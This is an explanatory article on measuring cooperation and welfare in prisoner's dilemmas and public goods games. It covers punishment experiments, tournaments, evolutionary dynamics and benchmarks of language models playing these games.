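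Computer scientists use two ratios to compare the best possible total payoff with the total in equilibrium. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines the price of anarchy as the best total divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best Nash equilibrium instead. In a single round of the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation gives the best total, 6, and mutual defection, the only equilibrium, gives 2, so both ratios are 3.

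When the game is repeated with a continuation probability of 0.9, constant defection is still the worst equilibrium, so the price of anarchy stays at 3. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium too, which lowers the price of stability to 1. Both figures depend on the game's equilibria, not on observed play. A researcher can calculate a similar ratio for observed play by dividing the best total by the observed total, which gives 6/4 = 1.5 for Collapse and 6/5 = 1.2 for Alternation.

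Adding a constant to every payoff changes the price of anarchy but not the players' incentives. If every player gets 1 more point in every outcome, it falls from 3 to 8/4 = 2. If every player gets 1 point less, mutual defection gives a payoff of 0 and the price of anarchy is undefined. Efficiency also changes when a constant is added, but the normalised payoff does not, because the constant cancels out.

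### When the cooperation rate fixes joint earnings

Suppose that two players both cooperate in a share q of rounds, exactly one cooperates in a share m, and neither does in a share d. Together they earn 2R in a round of mutual cooperation, T + S in a round with one cooperator and 2P in a round of mutual defection. Their average joint payoff per round is therefore

2Rq + (T + S)m + 2Pd.

The cooperation rate is c = q + m/2, since only half the choices are cooperative when one player defects. The three shares add up to 1, so q = c − m/2 and d = 1 − c − m/2. Substituting these gives

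joint payoff = 2P + 2(R − P)c + (T + S − R − P)m.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the joint payoff is 2 + 4c + m. All four records have c = 0.5. In Alternation and Exploitation, exactly one player cooperates in every round, so m = 1 and the joint payoff is 5. In Collapse and Recovery, m = 0 and the joint payoff is 4.

If T + S = R + P, the last term disappears and the cooperation rate alone determines the joint payoff. The condition is the same as T − R = P − S, which means that defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the other does. Capraro and Halpern's version of the prisoner's dilemma always meets this condition. A cooperator gives up a fixed amount to give the other player a larger fixed amount, so every cooperative choice adds the difference to the total. The normalised group payoff then equals the cooperation rate, so reporting both gives no more information about the group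 than reporting one.

Several published sets of payoffs have this property, including 3, 2, 1, 0 and the 3, 2, 0, −1 of *Interactive Benchmarks*. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses payoffs that work out to 4, 3, 1, 0, and *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) uses 2, 1, 0, −1.

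In such games, we can even calculate the number of cooperative choices from the players' payoffs. In the ten matches printed in *Interactive Benchmarks*, Gemini-3-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 earned 70 points each. Each cooperative choice takes 1 point from the player and gives the other player 3, adding 2 to the total, so the combined 140 points mean 70 cooperative choices. Because the two models earned the same amount, each must have cooperated 35 times. One agent's payoff alone is not enough to calculate how often it cooperated, because the payoff also depends on its partner's cooperation.

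Other games lack the property, and the sign of the last term varies. The table lists T, R, P and S in that order.

| Payoffs | Where used | T + S − R − P | Normalised group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Pal and colleagues, among others | 1 | c + 0.25m |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | Affonso's harsh version | 3 | c + 0.75m |
| 50, 32, 25, 12 | Dal Bó and Fréchette, lowest reward | 5 | c + 0.36m |
| 50, 40, 25, 12 | Dal Bó and Fréchette, middle reward | −3 | c − 0.10m |
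| 50, 48, 25, 12 | Dal Bó and Fréchette, highest reward | −11 | c − 0.24m |
| 37, 30, 17, 0 | Anwar and Georgalos | −10 | c − 0.38m |

At a given cooperation rate, a pair earns most in the first three games if the players cooperate in different rounds, and most in the last three if they cooperate in the same rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment includes treatments of both kinds, so comparing joint earnings across them mixes treatments where cooperating in different rounds raises earnings with treatments where it lowers them.

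How much this matters depends on the cooperation rate, because m can't exceed the smaller of 2c and 2(1 − c). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the joint payoff is between 5.6 and 5.8 at a cooperation rate of 90 per cent, and between 4 and 5 at 50 per cent.

A reader can also use the formula to recover a figure that a study left out. If a paper with these payoffs reports a cooperation rate of 60 per cent and a joint payoff of 4.9, then m = 4.9 − 2 − 2.4 = 0.5, and mutual cooperation occurred in 60 − 25 = 35 per cent of rounds. Both averages must cover the same rounds and both players. Rounding also matters, because an error of half a percentage point in c shifts m by two percentage points.

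Ordinary public goods games behave like the prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed cost and benefit. In the three-player version from *The Memory Curse*, each point a player contributes adds half a point to the group's total, so the normalised payoff equals the average share contributed.

### Punishment and net earnings

The formula assumes that players' earnings come only from their choices to cooperate or defect. In many experiments, players can also pay to punish each other, and the group loses this money.

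Suppose that four players have 20 coins each and contributions are multiplied by 2. If the players contribute 60 per cent of their coins, they earn 32 + 96 = 128 coins in total. Now suppose that punishment raises contributions to 80 per cent, which would bring the total to 144 coins, but the players spend 5 coins on punishing and each of those coins takes 3 from its target. The group loses 20 coins and ends with 124, so it earns less than before even though it contributes a third more.

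Experiments from around 2000 established that the threat of punishment deters free-riding. Alsobay and colleagues cite three later studies (Dreber et al., Herrmann et al. and Wu et al.) in which the costs of punishment could outweigh its benefits. Dreber's team had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with costly punishment as a third option in each round. The option raised cooperation but not the group's average payoff. According to Harvard's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), the five highest earners never punished anyone, and the lowest earners tended to punish most. That correlation doesn't show that punishing caused the low earnings, because a player who met many defectors had both lower earnings and more reason to punish.

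*When Punishment Pays* objects to the design. A player who punished in a round could not also cooperate in it, whereas in most experiments punishment follows the contributions. Two players also hardly need punishment, since each can respond to a defection by defecting. In a larger group, defecting hurts the cooperators as well, so a penalty aimed at one person may be worth its cost.

Results also depend on which groups and rounds go into the average. *Social preferences in the public goods game* describes an experiment that grouped people by how cooperative they were. The most cooperative groups contributed a lot with or without punishment, so punishment only cost them money. The less cooperative groups contributed much more with punishment, but earned significantly more only in some treatments. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*,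 groups that could punish earned less than the others in early rounds, although the difference from groups with no sanction was not quite statistically significant. Earnings then rose in the groups that could punish and stayed flat in those with no sanction. The mean payoff from a short match would have mostly reflected the cost of punishment.

### The integrative experiment

Alsobay and colleagues set out to find when punishment pays by varying many features of the game at once. They recruited 7,100 people online and recorded 147,618 decisions in 360 experimental conditions. Each set of conditions came in two versions, identical except that players could punish in one and not in the other. The features they varied included:

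- group size (2 to 20 players) and length (1 to 30 rounds);
- the marginal per capita return (0.06 to 0.7);
- whether players could chat, see each other's earnings or reward each other;
- whether they could contribute any amount or only all or nothing;
- whether their coins started in their own account (opt-in) or in the common fund (opt-out);
- the price of punishing and the damage it did.

The first wave covered 320 conditions, nearly all with a single game, to spread the data as widely as possible. The second wave covered 40 new conditions with 8 to 12 games each, to check the findings more precisely.

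| | First wave, no punishment | First wave, punishment | Second wave, no punishment | Second wave, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised payoff | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Without punishment, the two rows nearly match, as expected in a public goods game without other costs. With punishment, contributions of 80 per cent would have brought a normalised payoff of about 0.80, but groups reached only 0.63. The difference of 0.17 is a rough estimate of the payoff that punishment destroyed, and it is more than twice the gain from higher contributions. The estimate is rough because the contributions are averages over decisions and the payoffs over groups, and because rewards also affected earnings in some games. The average loss is less certain in the second wave, where the 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from −0.087 to 0.001.

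The averages conceal large differences between settings. In the second wave, punishment cut the normalised payoff from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The paper's headline range is from a 44 per cent reduction to a 43 per cent improvement, but the upper figure comes from the less precise first wave, where the researchers had to group different conditions into 20 clusters. The largest improvement in the second wave was 29 per cent. Even a range from a 44 per cent reduction to a 29 per cent improvement is probably too wide. The paper estimates that only a little over a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences and that the rest is sampling error, which tends to push the highest and lowest results apart.

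To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first-wave data to predict a group's efficiency with punishment from the game's features and the efficiency without punishment. They then scrambled one feature at a time in the second-wave data and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Link to earnings under punishment |
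|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | Higher when players can chat |
| Opt-out instead of opt-in | 18% | Higher if players can contribute any amount, lower if it's all or nothing |
| Length of game | 11.5% | Longer games help only when players can chat |
| Rewards available | 4.6% | Higher |

Long games with chat were less beneficial when earnings were visible. The damage per coin spent on punishing, which many earlier studies had examined, made almost no difference to the predictions.

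Chat may look more important than it is because the model predicts earnings with punishment, not the change in earnings that punishment causes, and people who can talk probably earn more even without punishment. The efficiency without punishment should account for this, but in the first wave it usually came from a single game, which is a noisy measure of how well such groups do.

The model explained 53 per cent of the variation in the second wave. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2 per cent, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5 per cent. No individual forecaster beat the model, but with only 20 settings to predict, its advantage over the academics' average forecast falls just short of statistical significance. *Science* published the study in April 2026. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns against applying the results directly to policy in MIT Sloan's *Integrative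 experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026).

Findings from such a broad sample of settings are valuable because the earlier literature may be one-sided. *Punishment*, a review, reports signs that studies were more likely to be published if they found that punishment increased cooperation.

### Punishment, reward and the best level of cooperation

Han and colleagues compared punishment with reward in a mathematical model of 50 players who tend to imitate those with higher payoffs. The players face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Some cooperators also give up 1 point to punish each defector they meet or, in a second version, to reward each cooperator. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced a higher total payoff. As each punishment did more damage, with the punisher still giving up 1 point, cooperation tended to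 rise and the total payoff tended to fall.

Part of reward's advantage comes from the assumption that a reward gives the recipient more than it takes from the giver. If a reward takes 1 point from the giver and gives the recipient 3, two players who reward each other each gain 2 points on top of what they earn from cooperating. Mutual reward can similarly raise the normalised payoff above 1 in experiments. Alsobay and colleagues left out one game because its players had set up a system of mutual reward.

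In another version of the model, an institution funds the incentives, and Han and colleagues subtract its spending from the players' total payoff. When each point spent raised a cooperator's payoff by only 0.7 points, the total was highest at about 50 per cent cooperation. Larger rewards would have produced more cooperators, but the points lost in providing them would have exceeded the gains from the extra cooperation. When each point spent on punishment took 3 points from defectors, the total was highest at about 80 per cent cooperation. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) extend this approach by looking for the incentives that maximise total payoff instead of cooperation.

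### Utilitarian welfare and the self-interest level

In some games there is no button marked "cooperate", so researchers have to define cooperation by its effect on payoffs. This is common in Markov games, where the players' actions also change the situation they face next, as when fishing crews reduce the stock in a lake. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, sort the players' policies into cooperative and defecting ones and call the game a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

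1. Utilitarian welfare is higher when a player cooperates than when the same player defects, whatever the others do.
2. Each player does better by defecting in at least one situation.
3. Every player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Utilitarian welfare is the unweighted sum of all players' rewards. For a fixed group and number of rounds, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the group mean payoff, and neither measure depends on how the players divide the total.

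In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the first condition means that 2R > T + S > 2P. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 meets it, since 6 > 5 > 2, but the harsh version doesn't, since a lone defection raises the total from 6 to 7. The welfare measure also matters. Willis and colleagues (2023) point out that the prisoner's dilemma is no longer a social dilemma if welfare is the payoff of the worst-off player, because cooperating with a defector lowers that payoff from P to S.

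The self-interest level, introduced in that paper, measures how far individual and group interests diverge in a game. Before playing, all players agree to keep the same share of their rewards and split the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share they can keep while cooperation remains each player's best choice whatever the others do.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the other player cooperates, a player has 3 after the exchange by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 5(1 − s) and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6. The same reasoning shows that the self-interest level in a public goods game equals the marginal per capita return.

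| Game | Price of anarchy (one round) | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Payoffs 3, 2, 0, −1 | undefined | 0.75 |
| Payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Three-player public goods game, multiplier 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first two games differ only by 1 point in every payoff. They have the same self-interest level, but the price of anarchy exists for only one of them. The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses in equilibrium, while the self-interest level measures how strongly individuals are tempted to defect. The public goods game has the lowest value of both measures in the table, so its players lose the least in equilibrium but need to share the most. Apt and Schäfer's "selfishness level" is a related measure, based on the fraction of the group's total that each player would have to receive as a bonus.

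The self-interest level is calculated without using players' moves, so it doesn't measure how often anyone cooperates. Every model in *Interactive Benchmarks* played a game with a level of 0.75, whether or not the model cooperated. The level also doesn't account for the future. Willis and colleagues show that it stays the same when players repeat a game a known number of times, but cooperation can be an equilibrium without any sharing if the continuation probability is high enough.

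#### Estimates from trained agents

Exact calculation is impractical in a complex Markov game, so in the 2025 paper Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They first let the agents learn to pursue their own rewards, then made them share more and more of those rewards until the group's total reward stopped improving. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and not at all once a patch is empty. Selfish agents stripped the patches. When agents kept 33 per cent of their rewards, the group's total averaged 295, but at 29 per cent it reached 540. The estimated level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, each agent gives about 12 per cent of its rewards to each of the other six.

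In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. The estimate for this game is between 0.25 and 0.29. After training with shared rewards, one agent in a recorded run cleaned full time and picked no apples, so its mean payoff before sharing was zero, although the others' harvest depended on its work.

These estimates depend partly on how the agents learn. Agents that began training without selfish habits learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their rewards. The standard for full cooperation also depends on learning, because it was the total that agents achieved when trained to maximise the group's reward. That total can be well below the best possible. In Commons Harvest, one agent playing alone collected more apples than all seven did together, even after the seven had learned to cooperate.

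A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Some of its mushrooms reward only the eater and others reward the whole group, but the total reward was highest when one of the five agents followed the "defecting" policy, and sharing rewards did not raise it.

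## How scores depend on the opponents

An agent's mean payoff and cooperation rate both depend on the opponents it played. Suppose the strategies always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat play ten-round matches against one another and against copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows what the strategy in each row earns per round.

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
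|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.47 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.30 |

Always defect has the highest average score. If a second copy of tit-for-tat enters, the averages become 2.25 for always cooperate, 2.20 for always defect and 2.48 for tit-for-tat, so always defect falls to last place even though the strategies have not changed. Tit-for-tat's cooperation rate also rises, from 70 to 77.5 per cent, because always defect is now a smaller part of the field.

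Researchers choose opponents in four main ways. In self-play, an agent plays copies of itself. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 3 in self-play, so these scores don't show that always cooperate is easier to exploit. In a round-robin with cross-play, every agent plays every other, so average scores depend on which agents entered. Researchers can also test every agent against the same fixed opponents, such as the 13 programs in Affonso's study. In the fourth approach, the mix of opponents changes as successful agents become more common.

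### The replicator rule

Game theorists often model such a changing population with the replicator rule. One common version is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄,

where xᵢ is strategy i's share of the population, xᵢ′ is its share one step later, fᵢ is its mean payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy that earns 10 per cent more than the average grows by 10 per cent. (This version requires positive payoffs.)

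In a population where a share x plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, the payoffs in the table give tit-for-tat a score of 3x + 0.9(1 − x) and always defect a score of 1.4x + (1 − x). At x = 0.5 these are 1.95 and 1.20, and the average is 1.575. Tit-for-tat's share therefore rises to 0.5 × 1.95/1.575, or 62 per cent. It reaches 74 and then 84 per cent in the next two steps, and continues towards 100.

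The two strategies earn the same at x = 1/17, or about 6 per cent. If tit-for-tat starts below that share, it meets too few copies of itself to make up for its first-round losses, and always defect takes over. The population's average payoff therefore ends near 3 if tit-for-tat starts above that share and near 1 if it starts below. The rule can't introduce a new strategy, so the result doesn't show how a strategy missing at the start would have done.

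### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod ran the best-known round-robin tournaments. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) recounts how, in 1979, he invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs, and 14 entered the first tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Axelrod ranked them by average points per match, where steady mutual cooperation earns 600 and steady mutual defection 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504.

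Tit-for-tat won the tournament without outscoring any opponent. It tied with seven of the other 14 programs and lost to the other seven by at most 5 points. Because tit-for-tat defects only in reply to a defection, an opponent can exploit it in at most one more round than it exploits the opponent, which is worth 5 points. Joss, the program with the most head-to-head wins, beat 12 opponents but came 12th, with an average of 304. (Rapoport and colleagues credit the 12 wins to the program in 11th place, but their table of scores shows that Joss had them.) Joss beat tit-for-tat by 230 to 225, but both scores were low.

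Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, including one that played randomly, and matches of random length. The entrants had seen an analysis of the first tournament, but tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod concluded that it did well because it never defected first, punished defection, returned to cooperation afterwards and was easy for others to understand.

The result of Axelrod's first tournament depended heavily on which programs entered. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first, so they earned about 600 points from each other. They differed mostly in their scores against two lower-ranked programs, Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat earned 597 points against Graaskamp, while the runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, earned 310. If we remove Graaskamp from the published scores, the runner-up wins with an average of 514 to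 tit-for-tat's 498.

Rapoport and colleagues tested another format, in which the 15 programs split into three groups of five and the group winners meet in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent of the tournaments and tit-for-tat won 11 per cent. Nice programs won nearly all the finals, so this weakens the case for tit-for-tat much more than the case for niceness.

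They also ranked the programs by head-to-head wins, as many sports do, which put tit-for-tat last. This is a weaker objection. Counting wins favours defection, because always defect can never lose a match on points, however few it earns. Entrants were told to collect as many points as possible, and a player with that goal has no reason to mind if an opponent gets a few more.

A round-robin can also reward an entrant for bringing its own opponents. A 2004 anniversary tournament allowed multiple entries, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another, according to Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*. The programs colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top three places. (Glynatsi and Knight give the total number of entries as 233, and Rapoport and colleagues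 as 223.)

Programs can recognise each other by opening with an agreed sequence of moves. If a helper then cooperates while its favoured teammate defects, the teammate earns 5 points a round and the helper earns none. The favoured program's high average is therefore weak evidence of how it would do without its helpers. The two programs also earn less together, 5 points a round instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated.

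### Which behaviour succeeds in varied fields

One remedy is to vary the opponents, as Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) did in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew random groups of between 3 and 195 strategies from a library of 195. Each group played four tournaments: a standard one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise (random reversals of moves), one with random endings, and one with both noise and random endings. The published paper reports 45,600 tournaments in total, while the 2020 preprint reports 45,686.

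The main results for noise and random endings use only tournaments in which the chance of a reversal, or of the match ending after a round, was at most 10 per cent. That leaves 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,134 with random endings and 117 with both. The table shows how strongly four kinds of behaviour correlated with finishing position. The signs are reversed, so a positive number means a better finish.

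| Behaviour | Standard | Noise | Random ending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after mutual cooperation | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Cooperating after being exploited | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.46 | −0.61 |
| Cooperating after mutual defection | −0.41 | −0.55 | −0.43 | −0.62 |
| Cooperation rate over all rounds | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.06 | −0.60 |

In standard tournaments, strategies did better if they kept mutual cooperation going and didn't cooperate with players who were defecting. A high overall cooperation rate was associated with success in these tournaments but with failure in noisy ones. In tournaments with random endings, it made almost no difference.

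Glynatsi and colleagues recommend that strategies be more generous when there is noise. Two results support this. In a regression that accounts for other features, the penalty for cooperating after being exploited is much smaller with noise (0.06) than without (0.30). Strategies that never forgave an exploitation were also common among the winners of standard tournaments but not among the winners of noisy ones. The correlations alone don't support the recommendation, since cooperating after being exploited went with a worse finish under noise than without it.

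The researchers also recommend adapting to the other entrants, because winners in most types of tournament cooperated about as often as the average entrant. That pattern may result from reciprocity rather than a separate skill. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates almost exactly as often as its opponents cooperate with it, without using any information about the average cooperation rate.

Scores depend as much on the range of settings as on the range of opponents. The preprint included every ending probability from 0 to 1, and at a probability of 0.5 a match lasts only two rounds on average. Over that range, the correlation between a strategy's cooperation rate and a good finish was −0.71, and the preprint advised cooperating only a tenth as often as the median entrant. When the ending probability is capped at 0.1, the correlation is 0.06. The published paper says that this restriction doesn't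 affect its general results, which is hard to reconcile with the change in the correlation.

No strategy did well everywhere, and tit-for-tat was no longer near the top. In the preprint, its median position in standard tournaments was about a third of the way down the ranking. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never won. Ten of the 15 most successful strategies in the preprint's standard tournaments came from that earlier project, which had trained them against part of the same library, so they succeeded against opponents much like those used in their training.

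### Six language models in uniform and selected populations

Tewolde and colleagues compared uniform and changing populations of language models. Their benchmark, *CoopEval*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models play the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a simultaneous trust game and a three-player public goods game, and are told to maximise their own points. In a single round with no further arrangement, all of them except GPT-4o nearly always defect.

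The researchers then add one of four mechanisms that might help:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. In a second version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, under a published plan that depends on who else has delegated.
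- Contracts: players can agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

For the last two mechanisms, the models propose mediators or contracts and vote on them. In theory, each mechanism has an equilibrium with full cooperation, but universal defection remains an equilibrium.

The models played in every possible combination, making more than 50,000 decisions. *CoopEval* scores them in three ways. The "mean" is a model's normalised payoff averaged over all combinations, which treats the six models as equally common. "Fitness" is what a model earns against the population that results from starting with equal shares and running 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The third score, the deviation rating, treats the choice of model as a game between users and rates each model by how much a user could gain by switching to it from an equilibrium of that game. Unlike the averages in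 the tit-for-tat example, these ratings are designed to stay the same when a copy of an entrant is added.

The table shows the average normalised payoff of the whole population. Tewolde and colleagues didn't run selection for reputation, where partners change too often to assign a payoff to each combination of models.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
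| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the small positive average comes largely from GPT-4o, which cooperates about half the time in most of the games. GPT-4o averages −0.13, while the models that exploit it average between 0.09 and 0.14. When selection removes GPT-4o, the remaining models' payoffs fall.

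Under repetition, selection raises the average from 0.59 to 0.99. The models don't learn during selection; their payoffs in each combination stay as measured, and only the frequency of each combination changes. The average is 0.59 if users choose among the six models at random, and 0.99 once they have moved to the models that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the mechanisms are robust against strong models. That holds for the six they tested, but different starting shares or a new exploitative model could change the outcome, as with tit-for-tat and always defect.

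The scores of the individual models under repetition and contracts are as follows. A lower deviation rank is better.

| Model | Repetition: mean | Fitness | Deviation rank | Contracts: mean | Fitness | Deviation rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 3.6 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.91 | 2.8 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
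| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.64 | 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.4 |

The population has a fitness of 0.99 under repetition, although no individual model does. The population figure weights each model by its final share in each game, so models with a final share near zero barely affect it. It can exceed every model's own average because different models did best in different games.

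A model's rank can change greatly with the mix of models in the population. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second best when all six models were equally common. By the end of selection, it ranked second worst and had lost nearly all of its share of the population. Claude's score under contracts rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice", which lowered its score less once GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected, had become rare.

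Both versions of Gemini have means above 1 under contracts, which is more than a player gets when everyone cooperates. This is possible because contracts move points between players. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If a contract makes one cooperator give the other half a point, they end with 1.5 and 2.5 points, or normalised payoffs of 0.5 and 1.5. The pair's average is still 1, so a score above 1 shows that a model received more than an equal share without showing that it created extra value.

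Models cooperated much less when their partners changed. With reputation information, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. Showing them more of the record slightly reduced cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when the continuation probability was lower, the opposite of what theory predicts. A model's cooperation rate with a steady partner is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat changing partners.

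Mediation depended more on the weaker models than contracts did. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and models nearly always accepted the winning contract. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. This explains why contracts did better than mediation when models had equal shares, and about the same after selection.

### Ratings that weigh cooperation by its recipient

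A plain cooperation rate gives the same credit for cooperating with a cooperator as for cooperating with a persistent defector. Singh describes three ratings that take the partner into account:

- The good-partner rating is the share of matches in which a player cooperated at least as often as its partner.
- The Eigenjesus rating rewards cooperation, and more so when the partner is itself cooperative.
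- The Eigenmoses rating rewards cooperating with cooperative players and defecting against uncooperative ones.

The last two are circular, since each player's rating depends on everyone else's. The usual way to calculate them is to find ratings s that satisfy

λ × s(i) = Σⱼ C(i, j) × s(j),

where C(i, j) is how often player i cooperates with player j, and λ is the largest constant for which a solution exists. (The ratings form an eigenvector, hence the names.) Eigenmoses replaces C with 2C − 1, which runs from −1 for constant defection to 1 for constant cooperation. Defecting against a player with a negative rating then raises one's own.

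The three strategies from the start of this section get these ratings, scaled so that always cooperate has 1 on the last two:

| Strategy | Good-partner | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 33% | 0 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 1 | 1.93 |

Always defect gets a third of the maximum good-partner rating from its match against itself, because neither player cooperated less than the other. Eigenjesus gives tit-for-tat and always cooperate the same rating because they differ only in how they treat a player whose rating is zero. Eigenmoses rates tit-for-tat far higher than always cooperate because its calculation includes a moral judgment that cooperating with always defect is a fault.

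These ratings depend on the opponents as much as a mean payoff does. Suppose ten players form a group of six and a group of four, and all of them cooperate within their group and defect against outsiders. Eigenjesus gives everyone in the larger group the same positive rating and everyone in the smaller group zero, although both groups behave identically. Eigenmoses rates one group as good and the other as equally bad, but its equation doesn't determine which is which, because it also holds with the signs reversed.

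Singh entered language models in a tournament against 240 programmed strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The paper defines all three ratings but gives no scores for them. It reports that the models outperformed many classical strategies and were nice, quick to retaliate and generous.

The paper's comparison with ten human players is unreliable. According to the introduction, the models adapted more slowly than people to a change in the opponent's strategy, but in the results table the best model took 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4. According to the conclusion, people cooperated more in the long run, but in the table their cooperation rate after a change is 62 per cent and the model's is 67. The model's reported payoff is also inconsistent with its cooperation rate, unless the two figures cover different rounds. With payoffs of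 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates in a share c of rounds can average at most 3c + 5(1 − c). The model cooperated in 81 per cent of rounds against fixed strategies, which limits its average to about 3.4, but the table reports 4.25.

### Evolving populations of generated strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of behaviour will spread if users copy whatever earns most. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, they had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing each move. For every style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. An "aggressive" player uses one of the 25 aggressive programs, drawn at random for each 1,000-round match. Cooperative and neutral players draw from their own sets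 in the same way.

The table shows the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies with the most direct style of prompt.

| Opponent | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Neutral player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Aggressive players outscored cooperative ones by 2.09 to 1.55 when they met, but cooperative players scored far more with each other. Whether a player looks cooperative also depends on the opponent, since the cooperative players cooperated in nearly every round with each other but in 37 per cent of rounds with aggressive players.

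Willis and colleagues then let populations of 12 players evolve through a Moran process, a version of selection for small groups. In each step, everyone plays everyone else. One player is then chosen, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a copy of it replaces a random player. The process stops when all 12 have the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

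We can predict the results from the payoff table. With four players of each attitude, aggressive players average 2.08 a round and cooperative ones 2.47, so aggressive players should take over less often than they would by chance. With eight aggressive players and two of each of the other two attitudes, all three attitudes average 1.94, so aggressive players should take over as often as they would by chance. In the results that Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) reproduces from the original study, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs in the balanced population, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance, and in 66 per cent of runs with the aggressive majority, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance.

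#### Newer models

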